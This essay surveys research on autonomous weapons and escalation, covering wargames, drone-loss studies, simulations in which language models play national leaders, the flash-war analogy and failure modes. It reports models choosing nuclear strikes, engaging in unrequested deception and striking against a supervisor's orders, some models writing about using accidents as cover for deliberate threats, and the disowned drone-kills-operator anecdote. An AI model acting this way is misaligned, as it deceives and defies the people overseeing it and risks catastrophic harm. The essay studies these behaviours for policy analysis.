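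A government that has had a real accident needs a way to prove that it was an accident. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about their deployed military systems that use machine learning. This could make honest explanations easier to believe, but a government could also use the forum to disguise an attack as an accident.

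Replacing soldiers with machines can also remove signals that soldiers send by being present. Troops stationed in an ally's territory show commitment partly because an invader would have to kill them, and their deaths would make it hard for their government to stay out of the war. Losing drones would put much less pressure on the government to fight. Restraint is also harder to show with machines. A soldier who does not take a clear shot has visibly made a choice, but an autonomous weapon that does not fire may have failed to detect the target.

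The weapon may also miss the other side's signals. A patrol boat crew that slows down and turns its gun away is trying to calm a confrontation, but a weapon that measures only speed, shape and distance could not recognize the gesture.

Uncrewed systems can also prevent misunderstandings. Lin-Greenberg cites an argument by Thomas Mahnken and two colleagues that surveillance drones stabilise crises by showing each side what the other is doing. A government that can see its neighbour's troops are still in barracks has less reason to fear an attack. However, a drone doesn't need to choose targets or fire to provide this benefit.

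### The RAND wargame

Jones supports the institute's warning about escalation with a wargame by RAND. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) examined how AI and autonomous systems might affect deterrence and escalation in conventional conflicts. Yuna Huh Wong, the report's lead author, described the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if decisions were made that fast.

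The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article, which draws on RAND's full report, recounts the game as follows:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. Because the carrier was not very modern, it lost little.
2. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
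3. On the instructions of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and drones launched from ships to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port. It sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. They then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, which caused the first deaths of the game.
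6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

Wong said the designers had speculated beforehand about a conflict in which robots destroyed only each other and nobody cared. Instead, the first human deaths "really raised the temperature", and the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

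The foundation attributes the escalation partly to the Americans' failure to understand the one-ship blockade. It suggests that China may have seen attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk because they killed nobody. Yet each attack brought Japanese and American forces closer to killing a crew. This is inadvertent escalation, since China intended its attacks but misjudged the response. In the foundation's account, nothing malfunctions, and the step that caused the first deaths results from a decision by Japan and the United States that China's behaviour had become unacceptable.

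One of RAND's main findings was that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Some findings were less alarming; for example, allies may not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment to defend them.

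Players also changed their systems' autonomous settings to show resolve. The logic is that a threat becomes more believable when the person making it has less power to call it off. But if the threat fails to deter, that person also has less power to prevent the fighting.

The foundation's article also describes a RAND comparison in which escalation is less likely, and mistakes do less harm, when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. People then have time to intervene, and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. The most dangerous combination is machines making decisions that put people at risk. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement in the game, and China was closer to the dangerous one. But Japan and the United States were also more passive. China decided when to escalate, and they withdrew, so a military planner could reasonably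 conclude that restraint is a disadvantage.

RAND called the report "exploratory" and recommended wargaming more scenarios. The foundation adds that results depend on the participants, so a real crisis might unfold differently. The autonomous weapons in the game were also hypothetical future systems, so the game is better evidence of how people might respond to such machines than of how the machines would perform.

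Both of Jones's quotations match RAND's published findings word for word, and the second keeps the cautious phrase "could lead to". But Jones wrote that RAND "found" and "concluded" these things without mentioning that the report was exploratory or that a wargame provides limited evidence. Jones also used the quotations to support a claim about "accidental" escalation, when RAND's word was "inadvertent". The difference matters for policy because a reader who thinks RAND's machines malfunctioned may suppose that better testing would have prevented the escalation. Jones also omitted RAND's comparison of people and machines as decision-makers, which would have supported the institute's call for human control more directly than the quotation about speed did.

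### Retaliation for lost drones

The strongest evidence against the campaigners' account is how states respond when an adversary destroys their drones. On 20 June 2019, during a period of high tension, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The United States retaliated with a cyberattack but did not bomb Iran. President Trump noted that the drone was unmanned and said a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) likewise concluded that the incident did not start a broader war because the aircraft was a drone.

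Turkey and Russia provide a closer comparison. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is imperfect because the jet was Russia's second loss in two months, and Moscow may have been running out of patience.

Lin-Greenberg designed his wargames to remove that kind of doubt. He recruited 28 people with American military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response to the same crisis. Katunia, a fictional country, had shot down an unarmed American surveillance aircraft over Dakastan, a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12, a small plane whose crew of four had died.

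All three of the other teams recommended a military strike, but none of the drone teams did. The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. Some participants joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But Lin-Greenberg found that the drone teams worried more than he had expected about appearing weak and encouraging further attacks.

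The death of a crew made teams more willing to use force, but these teams too tried to limit the conflict. In one team, an officer argued for moving forces into position first and attacking only if Katunia's behaviour did not change, while another officer wanted to hit a whole company of missile launchers or a command post. The team settled on one missile site, which an American aircraft could strike without leaving Dakastan's airspace. Other teams chose targets that they thought would cause few casualties.

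Three of the seven teams had lost a crew, and those three were the only ones to recommend strikes. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance of the three recommendations coming from exactly those teams would have been 1 in 35. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, although seven games are not enough to show how large the effect is or how it varies between crises. To check the result, Lin-Greenberg gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers and asked them to choose from five responses, from no action to an airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone. They chose harsher ones for a crewed aircraft even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone cannot explain the difference.

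The wargames had no opposing team that could surprise the players, and all the participants had American military backgrounds. Elected leaders might pay more attention to public opinion, and another country's officers might respond differently. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if an enemy keeps shooting drones down, especially when the country flying them has only a few.

Restraint after each loss can also encourage more attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more likely to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation. Suppose a country retaliates for 40% of the crewed aircraft it loses but only 10% of the drones. Using drones would then reduce the number of retaliations unless the country lost more than four times as many drones as it would have lost crewed aircraft. Even then, each retaliation may be milder.

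In an earlier version of the study, Lin-Greenberg (2018) argued that drones lead states to use force more often but help to limit escalation during crises. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about the book in which he later developed this idea, he says that leaders are more willing to use drones in disputes and less likely to retaliate when they lose one. He says drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", which means states can confront each other violently without taking the step that would once have led to war. This is compatible with the campaigners' threshold argument, but it weakens the assumption that more uses of force must mean bigger wars.

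The RAND game shows how this advantage could fail. China's attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft looked like additional low rungs on the escalation ladder, and Japan and the United States tolerated some of them. But the attacks accumulated until the allies sank a crewed submarine. Additional rungs give leaders more places to stop, but they also let a conflict escalate a long way before anyone regards it as serious. The evidence does not show which effect is stronger over a long crisis, because Lin-Greenberg's teams responded to only one incident.

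Lin-Greenberg's findings apply to autonomous weapons only in part. The drones in his scenarios were unarmed, remotely piloted, and the targets of the attack. The campaigners' most worrying case is an autonomous weapon that kills people by mistake, and in both the RAND game and his wargames, human deaths made the response harsher. Governments might be more forgiving if they knew a machine had made the mistake, but his experiments did not test this. The best-supported conclusion is that replacing crews with machines makes losses less provocative, which doesn't show that letting the machines choose their own targets is safe.

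### Crises played by language models

Researchers have also studied escalation by asking large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to play national leaders in simulated crises. These experiments test the advice AI might give leaders, not whether an autonomous weapon can recognise its target. They matter because armed forces are beginning to use language models to plan and compare options. *Algorithmic Stability*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, lists reliance on brittle and opaque AI recommendations among the ways AI could destabilise relations between states.

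Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an influential early experiment in 2024 that tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played eight countries over 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. It adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

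GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model that had not been trained to give answers people rate highly. This suggests that such training can reduce escalation, though it did not eliminate it in the other models. All five models are now old, but Fujimoto and Benz report similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer ones. Those models took catastrophic actions and engaged in deception that nobody had asked for, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Models with stronger reasoning were not safer in that study.

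In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter argued that users could reduce escalation without technical skill. They repeated Rivera's neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. In some runs they lowered the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. In others they added a short instruction to think privately about a particular question before acting. They ran each version ten times and scored every action from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for a nuclear attack.

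| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, lowering the average score by 8%. The model launched no nuclear attacks when instructed to consider de-escalation. The original version averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country in each simulation, or about six across all eight countries and ten runs. If those six came from only one or two runs, their absence from the ten runs with the instruction could be partly due to chance.

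Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their results do show that a model's behaviour in one setting is not a fixed trait. But they tested a single model, and every version still escalated somewhat by the end of the game. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. An adviser that always recommended surrender would get a very low escalation score, so a low score alone does not show that a model gives good advice.

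In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 crisis games against each other as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

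Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games. Gemini did so in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

Payne also built accidents into the games. The computer occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act. The affected model knew this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini ever chose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

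Some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents. In one game, Claude wrote that an accidental escalation might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the opponent would see both as part of one plan. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident might convince its opponent that it was willing to escalate unpredictably. An accident can therefore become part of a deliberate strategy, which makes the categories harder to apply during a crisis.

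The model's behavior in the games also depended heavily on the situation. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that opponents took advantage of it, and it lost every time. When there was a deadline, it won 75% of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed. Even so, a tester who tried GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have badly misjudged its behavior. The losses also show a problem with Elbaum and Panter's remedy, since a model instructed to de-escalate might score well on their scale and still invite aggression.

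Much of the escalation may come from the rules of the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, both played by AI. Their models could propose any move, whereas Payne's chose from a list. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

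League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the goal from that of the open choice of moves. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to do so. If the goal matters most, a cautious model could still give dangerous advice to a leader who asks how to win. Training could also be responsible. League and Dawson cite Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who suspect that models learn from far more writing about coercion and nuclear strategy than about stepping back from a crisis.

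It is also unclear whether people would do better. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to national security experts and to language models. An early version of the study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), found considerable overlap between their answers. Payne, summarising the research, instead emphasises that the models were significantly more aggressive and that the wording of the scenario strongly affected them. No one can check either group's answers against a real nuclear war. League and Dawson also found signs that models sometimes repeat history instead of reasoning about the current situation. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier.

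## Fast reactions between opposing systems

In a "flash war", opposing automated systems would react to each other faster than people could intervene. The term comes from "flash crash", a sudden collapse of market prices in which automated trading plays a large part. Officers in Lin-Greenberg's wargames, by contrast, had half an hour to decide how to respond to the loss of an aircraft.

The argument has four premises:

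1. Opposing systems react to each other automatically.
2. Each reaction can provoke a stronger one.
3. The chain of reactions moves too fast for people to stop it.
4. Neither side can test the two systems together beforehand.

If all four are true, two governments could end up at war through a series of attacks that neither of them ordered.

### The main versions of the argument

Sauer (2016) wrote *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* for the Arms Control Association, an American organisation that promotes arms-control agreements. Sauer is a political scientist and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. He noted that trading algorithms had already interacted in costly ways that nobody foresaw. He wrote that a rapid sequence of events between two adversaries' systems "could never be trained, tested, nor truly foreseen". He considered an uncontrolled escalation from crisis to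 war entirely possible, but did not estimate how likely it was.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe a severe crisis in which two countries' swarms of armed drones operate close to each other. The software must respond to any sign of attack within a split second, by evading or firing, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fire. Sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could start the fighting. The escalation would be accidental if the software mistook sunlight for a rocket flame, and inadvertent if it mistook the other side's deliberate manoeuvre for an attack.

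Altmann and Sauer contrast this with the Cold War, when false warnings of nuclear attack came from sunlight reflected off clouds and from a training tape loaded by mistake. People checked the warnings and held back. They had time because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Altmann and Sauer do not expect this kind of escalation when only one side has autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots lists their article among its resources.

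Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, has done much to develop the idea at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. His 2016 report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the term "tight coupling" from research on industrial accidents. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads to the next before people can react.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argues that competition in speed could lead governments to give up the time to react. A country that automates its responses makes its rivals less secure, so they automate theirs too, and all of them may end up with less control and no advantage. Scharre rejects the phrase "arms race" for military AI, partly because AI research was only about 0.7% of the US defence budget in 2020. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how his country should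 respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

Scharre has varied in how firmly he presents the danger, and the evidence better supports his more tentative version. In Foreign Policy (2018) he warned that a flash war would be "downright disastrous", while in a later interview with the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he asked whether one could happen.

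These accounts focus more on speed than on why each reaction would be stronger than the last. One possible reason is how governments program their systems. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a fictional story in which leaders program "red lines" into border drones and tighten them during negotiations to look tough. When one side crosses a line, the drones counterattack too hard and cross a more serious line on the other side. Leaders who try to reverse the process look weak. The story ends with almost everyone dead, an outcome the paper presents as a possibility, not a forecast.

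Another possible reason is the goal designers give the software. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* argues that escalation may be the best immediate move for a system built to maximise its chance of winning, even though both sides do worse when both escalate.

### A model of two systems

A chain of attacks can grow even if one side always answers with less force than it received. In a hypothetical conflict, side A's system answers every attack at 1.5 times its strength, and side B's system answers at 0.8 times. If B attacks with a strength of 100, A replies with 150 and B answers with 120. Each full exchange multiplies the force by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If B's system answered at only 0.6 times, the product would be 0.9 and the exchange would die down.

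| Full exchanges completed | Strength of B's latest attack if B answers at 0.8 | Strength of B's latest attack if B answers at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 90 |
| 2 | 144 | 81 |
| 5 | 249 | 59 |
| 10 | 619 | 35 |

Ten exchanges multiply the force by about 6.2 in one case and cut it to about a third in the other. The chain grows whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. A chain that dies down can still do great harm, since the total strength of all the attacks in the weaker case approaches 25 times that of the original attack.

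The chain grows without any component malfunctioning. Both systems correctly detect real attacks and respond as their designers intended. B's designers could even prove to an inspector that their system always uses less force than the enemy did.

Neither side can learn the product of the two multipliers by testing only its own system. A's engineers can measure their own multiplier of 1.5, but B keeps its multiplier secret and can change it with a software update. A's engineers could simulate B, but if they guessed 0.6 when the true figure was 0.8, the simulated conflict would die down when the real one would grow.

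Sauer's "never" is still too strong, because A does not need to know B's exact multiplier. If A's analysts were confident that B responds with at most 1.1 times the force it receives, A could keep the product of the two multipliers below 1 by responding with 0.9 times the force it receives. But A would then always hit back with less force than it received, which its commanders may see as a way to lose.

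More reliable weapons could make escalation more or less likely. Suppose B designed its system to answer at 0.8, but the sensors miss a quarter of A's attacks. Its average answer is then only 0.6, so the exchange tends to die down. If B fixes the sensors, the average rises to 0.8 and the exchange grows. However, better sensors should also cause fewer false alarms, so fewer exchanges would start.

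Faster exchanges leave people less time to act on the product but do not change it. The force reaches six times its original level after ten exchanges, which gives the two governments ten days at one exchange a day, or 20 seconds at one exchange every two seconds.

Many of the automatic weapons now in service, such as Phalanx, could not form such a chain of reactions, because shooting down an incoming missile gives the other side's system no attack to respond to. A chain becomes possible when a weapon also fires back at whoever launched the missile. Altmann and Sauer report that some advanced systems already target the source of incoming fire automatically.

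### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and securities markets, wrote the official account of the best-known flash crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Share prices were already falling that day because of bad economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an automatic program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

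High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. At about 2:41 they began selling them, and soon were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. High volume normally suggests plenty of buyers, but much of this volume was the same contracts changing hands. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

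At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Some of the pressure to sell eased, and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, when prices were rising quickly.

The trouble lasted longer for individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had paused because prices were moving so sharply, and some firms withdrew from the market. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by about 3:00. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40.

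Writers who compare the 2010 flash crash with war sometimes simplify it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls high-frequency trading the primary cause, but in *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) read the official report as showing "no one culprit". The center also says the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9% in five minutes. According to the CFTC and SEC, the main indexes had already lost more than 4% before they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes. The trading halt that helped the market recover was one exchange's automatic safeguard for futures, although Altmann and Sauer credit circuit breakers set up by monitoring authorities. The circuit breakers covering the whole stock market were never triggered.

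There may also have been deliberate interference. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with fraud and market manipulation. Encyclopedia.pub reports that the charges included using spoofing algorithms. Just before the crash, he had placed orders for thousands of E-Mini contracts that he planned to cancel. This makes the crash a closer parallel to war, where each side tries to deceive the other's machines.

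The crash is good evidence that programs can do serious damage together while each follows its instructions. Altmann and Sauer give a smaller example from 2011, when two sellers' pricing algorithms on Amazon reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. The price rose for weeks, and one of the sellers stepped in before anybody bought the book at that price.

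### How well the comparison fits war

A flash war would be harder to stop than a flash crash because a market operator can halt all trading at once, while no authority above states can impose a halt on two armies. Scharre acknowledges this difference, as do Altmann and Sauer. Exchanges could also cancel trades after the flash crash, but nobody can cancel an attack, so even a very short flash war could leave people dead and governments under pressure to retaliate.

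Finding out what had happened would also be harder. The American regulators had access to trading records from all sides and still took nearly five months to publish their findings. Two governments in a crisis would each have only their own records, and might have minutes to decide whether the other had meant to attack.

Another difference makes a flash war less likely. A trading program can buy and sell the same contract many times, but a missile can be fired only once. If A in the growing chain had a stock of 1,000 units of force, it would run out during its fifth reply. This would limit the automatic exchange, although a government that had just used up its drones might turn to more dangerous weapons.

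Weapons also take time to travel. Ships hundreds of kilometres apart cannot exchange fire every two seconds, so people may be able to intervene between attacks. A flash war is most plausible where opposing forces are already close together, as in Altmann and Sauer's scenario. It is also more plausible in cyber operations, where attacks can arrive almost immediately and do not use up ammunition. Robert Work named cyber and electronic warfare as the areas where the United States would let machines decide, because events there move faster than people can react.

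None of these writers cites a real flash war; they argue by analogy with markets and from imagined crises. Leys found in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that scholars had largely neglected the strategic effects of autonomous weapons, and constructed five scenarios to explore them. The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because a flash war requires both sides to have systems that answer attacks automatically, and defensive guns that shoot at missiles do not create that situation.

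People might also be part of the chain of reactions. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which the United States and China fight a limited nuclear exchange in May 2024. Neither side in the story has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and human leaders authorise the nuclear attacks. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law explains how this could happen. If a system warned that Russian tanks were crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land along the border between Poland and Lithuania, commanders would have only minutes to respond and might simply accept its advice. The center also calls this a flash war, although it would be slower than the one Altmann and Sauer describe because every exchange would include a human decision.

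### What a military pause would need

The five-second trading halt in 2010 is an attractive model for a military safeguard, but it has limits even in finance. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an advisory committee thought the halt had worked well but might be too short after major news. Regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares after 2010, but another flash crash followed on 24 August 2015.

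The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes something similar for war. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based, for example, on how fast the number of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons were increasing. A treaty would require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker linked to that measure. If fighting grew too quickly, the breakers would pause or reduce offensive action on all sides. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

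Such a pause would need both sides to agree on what was happening. The E-Mini had one price on one exchange, but two armies have different sensors and may record different attacks. If A's system detected that the threshold had been crossed and B's did not, only A would stop. The stock market had a similar problem in 2010, when firms paused separately and left too few buyers.

Each side would also need confidence that the other had installed the breaker. Altmann and Sauer note that no state would willingly let others inspect the software that runs its weapons, and that a state could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. The pause would also have to cover weapons already in flight. If A's missiles could not turn back, B would need permission to shoot them down, and both sides' systems would have to classify the interceptions as defensive.

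The center admits that a pause could favour aggressors. For example, a country might seize an island quickly and benefit when the breaker stopped the counterattack. The center suggests allowing proportionate defence but concedes that defenders might still suffer short-term defeats, which governments would probably find hard to accept. Altmann and Sauer considered a less ambitious agreement that would limit encounters between swarms and forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They thought that countries with autonomous weapons would refuse even that because they would lose too much military capability.

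A pause is in one respect easier in war than in a market, because one side can break a chain of reactions without a treaty. The chain continues only while both systems keep responding. If A's system had to wait for a person's approval before its second response, B's would soon have nothing to respond to, whatever software B used. But this is safe only if B's system is merely reacting. If B's government has ordered an invasion, waiting gives its forces more time to attack, and A may be unable to tell within a few seconds which is happening.

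Keeping autonomous forces apart would give people time to react without requiring either side to hold its fire. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes half an hour to cross 50 kilometres, but a missile travelling at one kilometre a second takes 50 seconds. The distance needed therefore depends on the fastest weapon either side has nearby.

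## Unpredictable failure and the limits of human supervision

A flash war could begin even if every weapon involved worked as its designers intended. Campaigners also worry about weapons that don't work as intended, a danger they usually call unpredictability. The word covers three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that the weapons fail often, that nobody can foresee how they will fail, and that nobody can explain afterwards why they behaved as they did.

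### Frequent, unforeseen and unexplained failures

Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video with machine learning, failed constantly when American forces first tried it in Somalia. The markers it placed on objects flickered on and off. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that this happened because the software assessed each frame separately and detected an object in some frames but not in others. Analysts found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the software. Although the failures were frequent, they had a clear cause and surprised nobody after the first few.

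A failure can also be rare and well understood, yet still come as a complete surprise. In February 2007, six American F-22 fighters were flying across the Pacific when their navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications shut down at the international date line. Apparently part of the code could not handle the change of date. Wood (2023) recounts in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that the aircraft got home and engineers soon fixed the fault.

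A failure can be rare and unexplained but still expected. Suppose engineers test an image-recognition model on 10,000 pictures of farm vehicles. It labels 20 of them as tanks, and nearly all 20 are red tractors seen from behind. A commander can now expect this mistake and keep a weapon that uses the model away from farmland, even if the engineers never discover why the model makes it.

| Example | Frequent? | Unforeseen? | Unexplained? |
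|---|---|---|---|
| Flickering detections in Somalia | Yes | No | No |
| F-22s at the date line | No | Yes | No |
| Red tractors labelled as tanks | No | No | Yes |

For safety, being able to foresee a failure matters more than being able to explain it. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of a targeting camera that mistakes trees for civilians. Soldiers know to look for the error if it appears in testing, but otherwise they have no reason to doubt the machine until after the shooting. An explanation matters more later, when investigators assign blame and engineers make repairs.

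People can foresee a kind of failure without knowing when it will happen. A commander who knows that a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in 500 can weigh that risk without knowing which vehicle it will misidentify. The campaigners' case is therefore strongest on kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test for.

### The claim that weapons are "unpredictable by design"

Jones goes further, writing for the Future of Life Institute that autonomous weapons are "unpredictable by design" because their makers program them to stay one step ahead of enemy systems. Jones names no weapon that works this way.

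The claim is partly true. In a 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes Scharre's warning that enemies can exploit an autonomous system whose behaviour they can predict. For example, if a drone always turns left when a radar detects it, an enemy can set an ambush on that side. Some military writers also want machines to surprise people. Andrew Hill and Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College, whose work Wood discusses, proposed a milestone for autonomous weapons in which a robotic system is poorly equipped for its task and has to explore new ways of fighting.

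But a weapon can surprise the enemy and still be predictable to its owner in the ways that matter. A designer could let a drone choose at random among twenty routes while fixed rules restrict it to attacking one type of radar in one area. Its commander would not know which route it would take, but would know what it was allowed to attack. Jones's claim is alarming only if the randomness extends to the choice of targets, and designers have little reason to want that. The US directive on autonomous weapons instead calls for weapons that their operators can understand.

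A machine that searches for new tactics may still find bad ones. In June 2023 news outlets reported a simulation that had not taken place, in which a US Air Force drone that earned points for destroying air defences killed the operator who kept vetoing its attacks. After being told not to kill the operator, it destroyed the control tower instead. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who had told the story, said he had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running such a simulation. Wood replies to critics who used the story that tests exist to find behaviour like this before a weapon enters service. Designers would treat it as a fault to remove, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they put it there on purpose.

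Jones's other reason for calling the weapons unpredictable, that learned software interacts in complex ways with a changing battlefield, has much better support.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. It can make a model much less accurate even when the software hasn't changed. ARI gives the example that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would perform worse in Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different.

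Maven's models have performed badly in unfamiliar conditions. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan managed only 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. ARI says Maven's image-recognition software at first had training data only from the Middle East and Afghanistan. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the software performed badly with snow and with tanks, especially tanks that had lost their turrets. American staff collected more satellite images, pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, and retrained the models overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find things, and the Americans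 passed the locations to Ukraine.

Engineers fixed the problem during the war, but they needed images from that war to do it, so they could not have finished beforehand. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to the review. While the models were still poor, people decided whether to carry out any attack, whereas an autonomous weapon would have used the same models to choose its targets itself.

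Results can also get worse when the model is as good as before but the mix of objects changes. Suppose a model detects 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks.

| | Military area | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks present | 100 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 100 | 5,000 |
| Tanks detected | 90 | 9 |
| Civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks | 1 | 50 |
| Share of detections that are tanks | 99% | 15% |

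Anyone who tested the model in the military area would find it almost always right when it reported a tank, but in the town its tank reports would usually be wrong. This is one reason American planners, as Manson reports, would accept more risk from such software at sea, where a miss hits water, than in a city.

### Why a model can be confident and wrong

Image-recognition models usually output a confidence score, but programming a weapon to hold fire when the score is low wouldn't reliably prevent mistakes, because the score doesn't necessarily measure how likely the model is to be correct.

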